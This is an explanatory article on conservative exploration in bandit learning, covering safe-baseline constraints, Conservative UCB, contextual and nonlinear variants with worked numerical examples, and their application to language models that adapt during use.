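# Safe-baseline guarantees for models that adapt at inference time

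## What does "no worse than a safe baseline" mean?

Conservative exploration is a branch of machine learning that studies systems that learn by trial while people already rely on them. Such a system has to try unfamiliar actions to improve, and some of those actions will be worse than what the operator did before. Conservative methods limit the system's total loss relative to a baseline, which is a trusted way of acting that the system can return to. Researchers developed these methods with web pages, advertising and medical trials in mind. The same problem now arises for language models whose behaviour changes during use.

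*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff et al., 2016) introduced the problem through a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small sum whenever a visitor clicks on its landing page. Its engineers have refined the page over years, but the manager suspects that another design would earn more. The company depends on this revenue and can never afford to fall more than 10% below its usual level. Standard learning algorithms experiment heavily at first, so they might bankrupt the company before they find a better page. The manager could test new designs on a tenth of the traffic, as internet companies often do. But telling apart two designs that perform almost equally well takes a long time, and stopping early could mean missing an improvement.

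A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Zonlex's actions are page designs, and its *baseline policy* is the engineers' existing choice. The *reward* is the number an action earns, here the value of a visitor's clicks. Zonlex faces a *bandit problem*, in which the learner picks one action each round and sees only that action's reward. A visitor who saw the old page therefore reveals nothing about how the new one would have done. *Exploration* means showing an unfamiliar page to find out how well it does. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. If regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, the learner is not improving, because it loses as much reward per visitor at the end as at the start.

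Low regret would not by itself keep Zonlex in business. Regret is a total over the whole period, so a model with low regret for the year could still lose enough money by March to bankrupt the company.

### The constraint and the budget

Write r₁, r₂ and so on for the expected reward of the learner's action in each round, and b₁, b₂ and so on for the expected reward of the action that the baseline would have taken. The constraint is then:

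r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α) × (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_t), for every round t.

The number α is the *slack*, the share of the baseline's performance that the learner may give up. For Zonlex it is 0.1. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) treats α as a measure of how much risk the manager will accept, since a small α allows only small losses and leaves little room to explore.

The left side minus the right side is the *budget*. Suppose the usual page earns 0.50 per visitor on average. With α = 0.1, the learner must average at least 0.45, so each visitor who sees the usual page adds 0.05 to the budget. After 100 such visitors, the budget is 5. A new page that earns 0.30 subtracts 0.15 per visitor, so the learner can show it to at most 33 people. A page that earns nothing subtracts 0.45 per visitor, so the learner can show it to at most 11. A page that earns 0.47 still adds 0.02 per visitor,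 even though it is worse than the usual page.

That last case shows that "no worse than the baseline" describes the formula only loosely. A learner could show a 0.45 page forever and still satisfy the constraint. The constraint only sets a floor, and the incentive to exceed it comes from the separate aim of keeping regret low.

The rewards in the formula are averages, so an unlucky afternoon with few clicks does not count as a breach. But the learner does not know the new pages' averages, so it has to work with a cautious estimate of its budget. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, does this. Wu and colleagues at first assume that the baseline's average is known, which is reasonable for a page that has run for years.

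### Four choices inside the constraint

**When it must hold.** If Zonlex checked only the total after 1,000 visitors, the learner could show the first 100 a page that earns nothing and the other 900 the usual page. The total would be 450, exactly 90% of the usual 500, so it would pass. Requiring the inequality at every t rules this out. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) also considers a middle course, in which a manager checks the total every few days. With a check every 500 visitors, the learner could still show the worthless page to the first 50. The choice matters most in the early rounds, when the learner has the least data.

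The learner's choices depend on noisy rewards, so the same method can do well in one run and badly in the next. A guarantee can therefore require the learner to meet the constraint on average or with high probability, and neither implies the other. If the baseline would earn 100 and the learner must earn at least 90, a method that earns 105 in 90% of runs and nothing in the rest averages 94.5. It meets the constraint on average but violates it in one run in ten. Another method might earn exactly 90 in 96% of runs and nothing in the rest. It meets the constraint with 96% probability, but its average of 86.4 is too low.

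When rewards cannot be negative, Wu and colleagues turn a high-probability guarantee into an average one by tightening the slack. If the constraint may fail with probability δ, the learner aims for a slack of (α − δ)/(1 − δ). With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.04, the slack is 0.0625. The learner then earns at least 93.75 in 96% of runs, so the average over all runs is at least 90 even if the rest earn nothing. A high-probability guarantee is more useful to an operator who will run the system once, like Zonlex, while someone who runs thousands of separate copies may care more about the average. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) study both kinds of constraint in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* and argue that high-probability constraints often make a learner too cautious.

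A constraint that is likely to hold at any given time may still be unlikely to hold throughout a run. For example, if twenty runs each break the constraint once over twenty weeks, each in a different week, then 95% of runs comply in any given week but none complies throughout. The guarantee in *Conservative Bandits* covers all rounds together with high probability. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) instead bounds the average shortfall at any round fixed in advance.

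The guarantee can cover the total reward or each action. A constraint on the total lets good rounds offset bad ones. That may suit a company's cash flow, but it suits a clinical trial much less, because patients who did well on the standard treatment do not compensate the next patient for a useless one. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, therefore require every action to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's in that round. This version is stricter, because if every round meets the constraint, the total does too. It also makes it pointless to build up a surplus over the required reward. Most conservative methods play the baseline early and use the surplus to explore later, and *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) points out that this plan fails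 once each episode, a self-contained stretch of interaction, has to meet the constraint by itself. The learner then needs grounds for thinking a new action is nearly as good as the baseline's before taking it. Even so, the limit applies to the expected effect of a treatment, and an individual patient can still do badly.

Pacchiano and colleagues give every action a cost as well as a reward, and require the expected cost in each round to stay below a fixed *risk limit*, written ρ here. In one of their examples, the reward is relief from a symptom and the cost is side effects. Because the limit applies from the first round, the learner must start with one action known to be safe.

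A fixed limit and a share of the baseline can give opposite verdicts. Let ρ be 5 harmful outcomes per 1,000. If the baseline causes 2, the learner may cause two and a half times as many and stay within the limit. If the baseline causes 8, the baseline itself is out of bounds. A limit relative to the baseline has the reverse weakness, since it accepts whatever harm the baseline already does. (Harm and lost reward are different quantities, and a constraint on one need not control the other.)

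If the allowance is proportional, with α = 0.1 and a baseline that earns 0.50 per visitor, the permitted shortfall is 50 after 1,000 visitors and 50,000 after a million. Hu and colleagues instead use an additive allowance, which is far stricter for long deployments because it stays fixed, or grows very slowly, however long the system runs.

A percentage also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) keep the (1 − α) form but apply it where the only feedback is which of two items a user prefers, and one of their cases is a pair of language model responses. Preferences reveal only differences in quality. Items worth 10 and 9 would produce the same choices as items worth 100 and 99, although 9 is 90% of 10 and 99 is 99% of 100. Deb and colleagues therefore score an item by its probability of beating the best item available in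 that round. The best item scores one half because it would be equally likely to win or lose against itself. They score a displayed pair by its better item. This is generous because a user who sees the baseline's answer beside a bad one counts as fully served, which is fair only if the user does not act on the bad one.

### Why the slack cannot be zero

Setting α = 0 would make the phrase literally true, but it would nearly stop the learner from learning. Each round on the baseline adds α times the baseline's reward to the budget, so with α = 0 the budget stays at zero. The learner could then try a new page only if it already had evidence that the page was at least as good as the baseline, which it can't get without trying the page. A tiny α is hardly better. If Zonlex expects a million visitors and sets α to one millionth, its total budget for the period is 0.50, enough to show a worthless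 page to one visitor.

Replacing α = 0 with a small fixed allowance B doesn't help much either. Because clicks are noisy, finding out whether a new page earns ε more than the old one takes on the order of 1/ε² visitors. If the page earns ε less, the test loses ε per visitor, or about 1/ε in total. An allowance of B is therefore only enough to detect differences larger than roughly 1/B. A page that is better by slightly less than that goes unnoticed, and over n visitors the company forgoes about n/B. Lattimore (2015) proved a precise version of this trade-off in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*. If the worst-case shortfall against one favoured action stays constant, the worst-case regret against all the others grows in proportion to n. A slack that is a share of the baseline avoids this problem because the allowance grows with time.

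The difficulty arises because the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. If it could see what every action would have earned, it could study the alternatives without leaving the baseline, and keeping its shortfall constant would hurt its performance very little. A baseline that already varies its actions can also help. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) proved that a learner can keep its average total shortfall to one unit and still learn, provided that the baseline gives every action at least some minimum probability. The learner then explores even while following the baseline. Hu and colleagues require less of the baseline when actions consist of parts, such as routes made of road segments. Each segment must lie on some route that the baseline uses, but the best route need not be among them. In both cases, learning slows down as the minimum probability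 shrinks.

### Language models as policies

A language model fits the definition of a policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defines it as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses, and uses "language model" and "policy" interchangeably. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the natural baseline policy is the model as its developer released it. Although a model's words are sampled at random, the probabilities of individual responses are in practice far too small to provide the coverage that Müller and colleagues need. A response of 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), each chosen with probability one half, has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰.

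*Inference-time adaptation* is any change in a deployed model's behaviour made while it is in use. It doesn't have to change the model itself. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. If the baseline writes a good response 20% of the time and the scorer is always right, best-of-4 returns a good one 59% of the time. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) treats such a method as an operation that turns one policy into another. A guarantee has to compare the performance of the resulting policy, called the *adapted policy*, with the baseline's.

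Choosing among samples requires very little access to the model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) assumes that outsiders can sample from the model but can't see its weights or the probabilities of its responses, as is typical of models offered through a paid interface. Steering token by token requires more access, because the system changes the probabilities of the next token as it generates the response, usually to favour continuations that score highly on some measure. A model can also learn from context, such as worked examples or corrections in the conversation, or from feedback that the system stores in a memory and consults later. The system can also update weights temporarily by briefly training some of the model's parameters, often a small added set, on material that arrives during use.

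For a constraint that adds up rewards over time, the main difference between these methods is whether anything carries over from one prompt to the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes learning, which changes a stored state that the system uses again, from extra computation, which usually does not.

| Way of adapting | Does it learn across rounds? |
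|---|---|
| Choosing among samples | No, each prompt starts afresh |
| Steering token by token | No, each prompt starts afresh |
| Learning from context | Within one conversation only |
| Learning from stored feedback | Yes |
| Temporary weight updates | Only if the system keeps them after the prompt |

A method that starts afresh on each prompt has no especially risky early period. It applies the same altered policy to the millionth prompt as to the first, so if it is 5% worse than the baseline on average, it stays 5% worse. A method that learns across rounds is in Zonlex's position, with the largest risk at the start and a possible gain afterwards. Niu and colleagues note that keeping the state also lets errors accumulate along with experience, while resetting it confines an error to one stretch of use.

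The labels in the table apply to the plain form of each method. Best-of-N learns across rounds if the operator adjusts its scorer after each user's reaction. A method that updates weights no longer learns across rounds if the system restores the original weights after every response.

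## How does a conservative bandit algorithm limit its losses?

For each visitor, Zonlex's learner must decide which page is most worth showing and whether the budget allows the risk of showing it. Ordinary bandit algorithms make only the first decision. Wu and colleagues added the second to one such algorithm, *upper confidence bound* (UCB) learning.

### Exploring with upper confidence bounds

A *confidence bound* is an upper or lower limit on an unknown average that holds with a stated probability. UCB computes an upper bound for each action and plays the action with the highest one. Suppose one page has averaged 0.50 over 1,000 visitors, with a margin of error of 0.04, and another has averaged 0.40 over 20 visitors, with a margin of 0.25. The upper bounds are 0.54 and 0.65, so UCB shows the second page even though its average is lower. Once the second page has had 200 visitors, its margin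 is about 0.08. If its average is still 0.40, its upper bound is 0.48, and UCB returns to the first page.

Wu and colleagues' simplest formula sets the margin after s plays of an action at √(ψ(s)/s), where ψ(s) = 2 log(Ks³/δ). K is the number of alternatives to the baseline, and δ is the accepted probability that any bound ever fails. The formula allows for noise with a standard deviation up to 1. Dividing by s makes the margin shrink as data accumulate. The s³ inside the logarithm widens it a little so that the bounds can hold throughout the run, not just at one moment fixed in advance.

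Over n rounds, UCB's regret is at most of order √(nK), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per visitor tends to zero as n grows. But UCB does not limit the loss early on, when every new page has a high upper bound only because few people have seen it.

### Saving first and exploring later

The obvious remedy is to build up the budget before exploring. This algorithm, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until the budget can cover R, UCB's worst-case regret over the whole run. Then it runs UCB with no further checks. If μ₀ is the baseline's average reward, each baseline round adds αμ₀ to the budget, so this takes R/(αμ₀) rounds. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, that is 20R rounds.

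R is of order √(Kn log(log(n)/δ)). For four new pages, 10,000 visitors and δ = 1/10,000, this comes to about 676 if the constant factor is 1. Saving would then take about 13,500 visitors, more than the company will have, so it would never test a new page. With a million visitors, saving would take about 138,000 of them. While saving, the company forgoes whatever a better page would have earned. The constraint can therefore multiply UCB's regret by up to about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here.

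Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that most of BudgetFirst's saving is unnecessary. BudgetFirst saves enough to cover UCB's regret over the entire run, but regret is measured against the best action, while the constraint requires only a share of the baseline's reward. Once UCB mostly picks actions better than the baseline, its own choices add to the budget.

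Let Δ₀ be the amount by which the best action beats the baseline. After m rounds of UCB, the shortfall against the constraint is at most about √(Km) − (αμ₀ + Δ₀)m, ignoring constants and logarithms. With K = 4 and Δ₀ = 0.1, this is 2√m − 0.15m, which peaks at about 6.7 after 44 rounds and then falls. About 133 baseline rounds are enough to cover the shortfall, however long the run. With the same simplifications, BudgetFirst would play the baseline for the first 4,000 rounds of a 10,000-round run. However, the operator has to know Δ₀ in advance, and a manager who already knew how much better the best page was would have much less to learn.

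### Conservative UCB

Conservative UCB does not need to know Δ₀. Each round, UCB proposes the action with the highest upper bound. The algorithm then makes a cautious estimate of what the budget would be after playing it:

(lower bounds of all actions played so far, added up) + (lower bound of the proposed action) − (1 − α)μ₀t.

Here t is the current round number, and each baseline round counts at its known value, μ₀. If the estimate is zero or more, the learner plays the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline and adds αμ₀ to the budget.

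For Zonlex, each baseline round adds 0.05 to the surplus over what the constraint requires. The lower bound for a page that nobody has seen is zero, because earnings cannot be negative, so a first trial can use up 0.45 of the surplus. Nine baseline rounds build up exactly that much, since they earn 4.5 and the constraint requires 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 by the tenth round. Each blind trial requires (1 − α)/α baseline rounds, whatever the baseline earns. A slack (α) of 5% requires 19 baseline rounds, and a slack of 1% requires 99.

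At first, the learner experiments on a tenth of the traffic, as an ordinary test would. The share grows later because the algorithm revalues all past trials whenever a lower bound changes. If 200 visitors have seen a page and its lower bound rises from 0 to 0.10, the estimated budget increases by 20, enough for 44 more blind trials. Once the lower bound passes 0.45, the learner adds to the estimated budget each time it shows the page, so it no longer needs the baseline to offset the page's trials.

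This can take a long time. Suppose a new page's true and observed averages are both 0.60, and K and δ are as before. Under the simple formula, the page's lower bound stays at zero for about the first 140 showings. The estimated shortfall from testing it peaks at about 101 after roughly 800 showings, and covering that takes about 2,000 baseline rounds. The lower bound passes 0.45 only after some 3,100 showings, even though the page has been adding to the true budget from the start. Clicks are less noisy than the formula allows for, so margins half as wide would be enough and would cut these numbers to roughly a quarter.

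If another page's lower bound is already higher than the baseline's average, the learner can also fall back on that page instead of the baseline. Using that page builds the budget faster and loses less. Wu and colleagues prefer this variant in practice, but argue that it improves regret by at most a constant factor.

### Why the constraint holds

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence bounds are correct throughout the run. When they are, each lower bound is at most the action's true average, so the estimated budget never exceeds the true budget. The learner plays an alternative only when the estimated budget after that round is at least zero, so the true budget is also at least zero. In every other round it plays the baseline, and the true budget grows. Since the true budget starts at zero, it never becomes negative.

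A single error probability covers all the bounds together, so the risk does not build up from round to round. Any other way of proposing actions would be as safe as UCB, provided the bounds remained valid.

Playing the baseline forever would also be safe, so the proof has to show that the baseline rounds come to an end. Consider the last round in which the learner falls back on the baseline. The estimated budget for the proposed action was negative, so everything saved in earlier baseline rounds must have been less than the shortfalls charged to the alternatives, plus at most 1. An alternative with true average μ that the learner has played s times has a charge of roughly

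s × ((1 − α)μ₀ − μ) + √(sL),

where L = ψ(n). The first term is the action's true shortfall against the constraint, and the second is the allowance for uncertainty.

If the action earns less than the constraint requires, the charge grows with every play, but UCB eventually stops playing it because an action that is worse than the best by Δ has the highest upper bound for at most about 4L/Δ² plays. If the action earns more than required, the first term is negative and eventually outweighs the square root, so the charge peaks and then declines, as it did for the 0.60 page. Each alternative's charge therefore has a maximum, and the sum of these maximums divided by αμ₀ is an upper limit on the number of baseline rounds.

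### What the constraint costs

Wu and colleagues' theorem combines the two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB meets the constraint in every round, and for every n its regret is of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

As before, n is the number of rounds, K the number of alternatives, α the slack and μ₀ the baseline's average reward. L is the logarithmic factor ψ(n), which grows very slowly. The first term is the regret of UCB without a constraint, and the second is the regret that the constraint adds. For Zonlex, leaving out L, the first term is 200 after 10,000 visitors and 2,000 after a million, while the second stays at 80. BudgetFirst's regret can reach about 20 times the first term, or 40,000 after a million visitors.

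The bound is not very useful for short runs. At 10,000 rounds, the simple formula gives an L of about 76, and the two terms become roughly 1,700 and 6,100. If the best page earns 0.60, showing everyone the usual page leads to a regret of only 1,000. Even ignoring constant factors, the bound exceeds the regret of never exploring until about 150,000 rounds.

No algorithm can entirely avoid the regret that the constraint adds. Wu and colleagues proved that any algorithm that meets the constraint on average has, in some problem, a regret of at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2 (the constants are rounded, and μ₀ must not be too close to 0 or 1). The worst-case regret of Conservative UCB is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

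An example shows where the first of these terms comes from. If α is 0.001, the learner may lose 5 in total over 10,000 rounds. Suppose there are four alternatives to the baseline, and either all four earn 0.2 less per round than the baseline, or one earns 0.2 more and the other three earn 0.2 less. With noise of standard deviation 1, the proof requires at least 6.25 trials of each alternative to tell these cases apart. If all four are worse, the trials lose 4 × 6.25 × 0.2 = 5, the entire allowance. A learner that explores less can miss the better alternative when there is one, and then forgoes 0.2 per round, or 2,000 over the run.

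The proof uses the constraint only at the final round, so checking only the final total improves the worst case by at most a logarithmic factor. It can still help a great deal in ordinary cases because the learner can explore early. The constraint matters less than one might expect from the formula unless α is small. In the Zonlex example with 10,000 rounds, the constraint's term is the larger one only when α is below about 0.0056.

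Yang and colleagues refined both the upper and lower bounds by taking the quality of the baseline into account. In their bounds, the added regret is of order KΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), again up to logarithms. For Zonlex this is about 53 if the best page beats the usual one by 0.1, and about 13 if it beats it by 0.01. The constraint adds less regret when the baseline is good, because the learner loses little by using the baseline while it builds up enough reward to explore. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' earlier lower bound, since the difficult problems in their proof all have a baseline that is far from optimal relative to αμ₀.

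### When the baseline's value is unknown

So far we have assumed that the learner knows μ₀. A company that has just redesigned its usual page, or has kept poor records, would have to estimate it. Wu and colleagues compute confidence bounds for the baseline too, and use its upper bound in the budget test. Overestimating the baseline is safe because it makes the requirement stricter.

Suppose the usual page earns 0.50 but the learner knows only that it earns at most 0.55. The required average is then 0.495 instead of 0.45. If the learner knew the true value, a new page with a lower bound of 0.47 would add 0.02 per visitor to its surplus. With only the upper bound, the same page subtracts 0.025. Until the learner knows the baseline better, it has to build up a larger surplus before trying new pages.

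The learner can make some decisions without knowing the baseline's value. If it has played the baseline in at least 90% of rounds, those rounds alone satisfy a 10% slack, whether the page earns 0.50 or 0.05, so it can always make its first blind trial after nine baseline rounds. The regret bound for the modified algorithm has the same form, and the constant in its main added term rises only from 6 to 7.

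### How much of the caution is necessary?

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms in a simulation where the baseline had a reward of 0.5, one action had a reward of 0.6 and three had rewards of 0.4. Always playing the baseline would have a regret of 0.1 per round. Each point in their results averages about 4,000 runs. They first varied α from 0 to 1 in runs of 10,000 rounds. The stricter the constraint, the worse Conservative UCB did compared with UCB. They then set α to 0.1 and tried runs of up to 100,000 rounds. At that length, Conservative UCB did nearly as well as UCB. Not knowing the baseline's value made relatively little difference.

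The experiment also included Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm from Lattimore's work on favouring one action, tuned to meet the constraint only at the end. It had very low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds. Its results therefore measure what the company gives up by insisting on safety from the start, at least in this one simple problem with five actions.

Garcelon and colleagues found that most of the loss comes from estimating the budget cautiously and very little from the constraint itself. They ran an idealised version of Conservative UCB that checked the constraint using the actions' true average rewards. Its regret was almost the same as UCB's, while the real algorithm's regret was much higher.

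Conservative UCB subtracts a separate margin of error for each action, as if the learner could have been lucky with all of them at once. Garcelon and colleagues' first improvement is to add up the rewards that the learner actually received from the alternatives and subtract one margin for luck in the total. This gives a tighter estimate because the margin on a total grows with the square root of the number of plays. For four pages shown 100 times each, the separate margins add up to 4 × √100 = 40 units, while a single margin for all 400 showings is √400 = 20. Only the proposed action still needs its own lower bound.

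The second improvement changes what the algorithm does when UCB's proposal fails the test. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Wu and colleagues had asked why its algorithm did not choose the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm does this, as long as that upper bound exceeds the baseline's average. Suppose UCB proposes an unseen page, which would require a budget of 0.45 when only 0.10 is available. Another page has a lower bound of 0.40 and an upper bound of 0.70. Showing it uses at most 0.05 of the budget and gives the learner information about an alternative to the baseline, which another baseline round would not.

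In simulations with ten actions, a slack of 5% and a million rounds, the tighter estimate alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. These figures are from the one problem out of 70 where the combined method had the smallest advantage. A comparable gain has not been proven, since the regret bound is of the same order as before and Conservative UCB was already close to optimal in the worst case.

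### Constraining the money actually earned

The same reviewer raised the more basic objection that if a company needs cash, the constraint should apply to the revenue it receives, not to averages that ignore luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) gives an algorithm for this version. Before each trial, the algorithm checks whether the total received so far would still meet the constraint if the trial earned nothing. If it would, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the action; otherwise, the learner plays the baseline.

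As with Conservative UCB, the first trial comes after nine baseline rounds. Suppose the tenth visitor clicks and earns the company 1. The total is now 5.5, and the constraint requires 4.95 by the eleventh round and 5.4 by the twelfth. The learner can therefore make two more trials immediately, even if neither earns anything. Under Conservative UCB, a single click would leave the new page's lower bound at zero, so the learner would need nine more baseline rounds before the next trial.

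This check uses no confidence bounds, so the constraint is certain to hold in every run, and therefore also on average. After a lucky start, however, the learner can keep showing a bad page, because the check counts the lucky clicks as reward. Du and colleagues proved that the expected regret added by the constraint does not grow with the length of the run. In their simulations with 24 to 144 actions, their algorithm had lower regret than Conservative UCB because it played the baseline less. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* has a similar result for rewards that depend linearly on known features, but its constraint holds with high probability.

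The certainty depends on the baseline. Du and colleagues assume that it gives a known, constant reward, like interest on a bank deposit, or at least a reward that never falls below a known positive amount. A web page does not meet this condition for individual visitors, since any of them may leave without clicking. Zonlex could treat each day as one round and use a reliable minimum for daily revenue, but it would then have far fewer rounds to learn from.

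### Checking less often

The algorithms described so far meet the constraint in every round. Garcelon and colleagues' version covers the case where the constraint is checked only periodically. It allows an action if playing the baseline for the rest of the period would be enough to satisfy the constraint at the next check.

In the earlier example of a check every 500 visitors, the 450 who see the usual page add 22.5 to the budget, which exactly covers the worthless page's 50 showings. In simulations of 20,000 rounds, regret came closer to ordinary UCB's as the checks became rarer. The two still differed with a single check at the end, because the cautious estimate ruled out some of UCB's choices.

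Garcelon and colleagues also proved that the constraint adds nothing to the regret bound once the checks are far enough apart. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' lower bound, in which the constraint dominates only when the slack is small relative to the length of the run. The checks need not be evenly spaced, as long as the learner is given the shortest possible interval between them. If a check could come at any moment, there may be no time to make up a loss first, so the learner must again meet the constraint in every round.

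## Does the guarantee hold with contexts, changing states or hostile rewards?

Conservative UCB assumes that each page has one fixed average reward, which the learner can estimate by showing the page often enough. In real settings, visitors differ, so a page may earn 0.60 from one kind of visitor and 0.20 from another. An action can also change the situation the learner faces next. Rewards may have no stable average, or an opponent may choose them. Researchers have built conservative algorithms for all of these settings, but each algorithm needs assumptions that the plain bandit did not, and in some settings staying safe means giving up more reward.

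### Contexts with linear rewards

In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees information about the situation before it chooses. Zonlex might know each visitor's country, device and time of day. With 50 countries, 3 devices and 24 hours, there are 3,600 kinds of visitor. For four new pages, Zonlex would have 14,400 separate averages to estimate, too many to learn one by one.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* makes the problem manageable by assuming that rewards are linear. A list of d numbers, called *features*, describes each pairing of a visitor with a page, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown but the same for everyone, so each reward gives the learner information about all the pages and visitors that share those features.

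The paper's algorithm, CLUCB, estimates the weights by least squares and keeps a *confidence set* around the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true weights in every round. The algorithm proposes the action with the highest reward under any weights in the set. It then looks for the weights in the set that are worst for the constraint, and plays the proposed action only if

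(lowest possible total for all trials so far and the proposed action) + (known rewards from baseline rounds) ≥ (1 − α) × (baseline's total).

Otherwise it plays the baseline. The safety proof is the same as before. If the true weights are in the set, the true total is at least as high as the lowest total that any weights in the set give.

CLUCB's test is less cautious than adding up separate lower bounds, because a single set of weights has to account for all the trials at once. Suppose a page earns 0.50 + x from phone users and 0.50 − x from computer users, and the learner knows only that x lies between −0.2 and 0.2. For one visitor of each kind, adding the separate lower bounds gives 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, while CLUCB's lower bound on the total is 1.00 because x cancels out.

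The constraint adds an amount of regret that does not grow with the length of the run. As with Conservative UCB, the proof looks at the last baseline round. Let n be the number of baseline rounds before it and m the number of trials. Since the test failed, roughly

αr × n ≤ c√m − (αr + Δ) × m,

leaving out a logarithm. Here r is the least that the baseline earns in any round, Δ is the least by which the best action beats it, and c is proportional to d. The square root is again the allowance for uncertainty. The right side peaks at c²/(4(αr + Δ)) and eventually becomes negative. With c = 4, αr = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, the peak is about 27, so CLUCB needs at most about 530 baseline rounds, however long it runs. In general, the number is of order d²/(αr(αr + Δ)), again up to logarithms. The penalty in Wu and colleagues' bound grows slowly with time because their proof uses the logarithm for the whole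 run, whereas here the logarithm depends only on where the peak lies.

Yang and colleagues showed that a penalty of this kind is unavoidable. They converted a lower bound on an unconstrained learner's regret into one for a conservative learner. If a conservative learner must lose a certain amount before it can identify good actions, it must first build up that amount by playing the baseline. For linear rewards, the unconstrained worst-case regret is of order d√m, and substituting this into the earlier budget calculation again gives d²/(αr(αr + Δ)). They also derived lower bounds for problems with changing states.

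The limit on baseline rounds requires r to be positive, so the baseline must earn some reward in every context. If the usual page earns nothing from some visitors, a long run of those visitors adds nothing to the budget. The constraint still holds, but the learner may have to wait much longer before it can explore.

CLUCB also needs to know what the baseline would earn from each visitor. Good records can supply this without revealing the weights. For example, if the usual page has never included a video, its records contain no information about the weight on videos. When the baseline's earnings are unknown, a variant called CLUCB2 uses an upper bound on what the baseline would have earned during the trials. Its added regret is of order d²/(αr)², which in the example above is three times as large as CLUCB's.

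The paper evaluated CLUCB on 100 actions with four features each, using the tenth-best action as the baseline. Linear UCB without the test broke the constraint in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small, while CLUCB never did. The simulated rewards were linear by construction, so the experiment did not test the linearity assumption.

### When the linear model is wrong

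Suppose length is a page's only feature. A short page earns 0.50 on average, a medium one 0.60 and a long one 0.10. After 1,000 visitors see the short page and another 1,000 see the medium one, a straight line through the two averages predicts 0.70 for the long page. If the confidence set is narrow, every line in it puts the long page above the 0.45 that the constraint requires. The learner may then show the long page when its true budget is zero, which would break the constraint immediately.

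More data does not fully correct the mistake, because no straight line fits all three averages. After 50 visitors have seen the long page, the fitted line still predicts 0.58 for it, more than for either of the others. After about 77 visitors, the line's slope reverses, but then it ranks the short page above the medium one, which is also wrong. The guarantee that the set contains the true weights does not apply here, since there are no true weights.

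*Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) replaces the linear model with any predictor that can learn as data arrive, such as a neural network. It still assumes *realizability*, meaning that some function the predictor could represent gives the correct expected costs, but this is a much weaker assumption than linearity.

Confidence sets are hard to construct for general functions, so their main algorithm, C-SquareCB, explores differently from UCB. It picks the action with the lowest predicted cost most of the time and gives each other action a probability of

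1/(K + γ × gap),

where K is the number of actions, the gap is the difference from the lowest predicted cost, and γ controls exploration. With γ = 100 and four actions with predicted costs of 0.30, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80, the probabilities are about 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. A higher γ makes the learner stick more closely to the apparent best action.

Before playing the chosen action, the algorithm adds up the predicted costs of all trials, including the new one, and the known costs of the baseline rounds. It then adds a single safety margin of

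16√(m(E + log(4/δ))),

where m is the number of past trials and E limits how much worse the predictor's total squared error can be than that of the best function available to it. If the sum exceeds the permitted cost, the learner plays the baseline. Deb and colleagues note that one could also test the constraint with the costs actually observed. That would be safe too, but they could not then limit the number of baseline rounds.

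The margin in the theorem is large. Deb and colleagues take E to be at least 1, so with δ = 0.01 the margin is at least 42 after one trial and 423 after a hundred. If the baseline's loss is 0.9 per round and α is 0.1, each baseline round adds 0.09 to the budget. With baseline rounds alone, covering a margin of 423 would take 4,700 rounds.

The regret bound has the same two-part form as CLUCB's. For K actions and T rounds it is of order

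√(KTE) + KE/(αy(αy + Δ)),

leaving out the dependence on δ, where y is the least that the baseline costs in any round. For sufficiently wide neural networks and contexts that do not coincide, E grows like log T. The constraint's cost therefore grows slowly with time, unlike CLUCB's. A second algorithm, C-FastCB, replaces √T in the first term with the square root of the best policy's total cost, up to logarithms. If the best policy costs 0.01 per round, its total after 10,000 rounds is 100, so the square root falls from 100 to 10.

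Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on six classification datasets, treating each class as an action. The loss was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one, and the baseline always gave the same answer. Over 5,000 rounds, both algorithms had lower regret than a conservative linear method while satisfying the constraint. Without the safety test, the same learners violated the constraint in some rounds. However, a constant baseline is easy to beat. The runs were also so short that the theorem's full margin would have left little room for learning, which suggests the experiments used a smaller margin.

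### A share of costs or a share of rewards

Deb and colleagues constrain cost instead of reward, requiring that the learner's total cost never exceed (1 + α) times the baseline's. The two versions are equivalent if the baseline succeeds half the time. With α = 0.1, the learner may then fail up to 55% of the time, so it must succeed at least 45% of the time.

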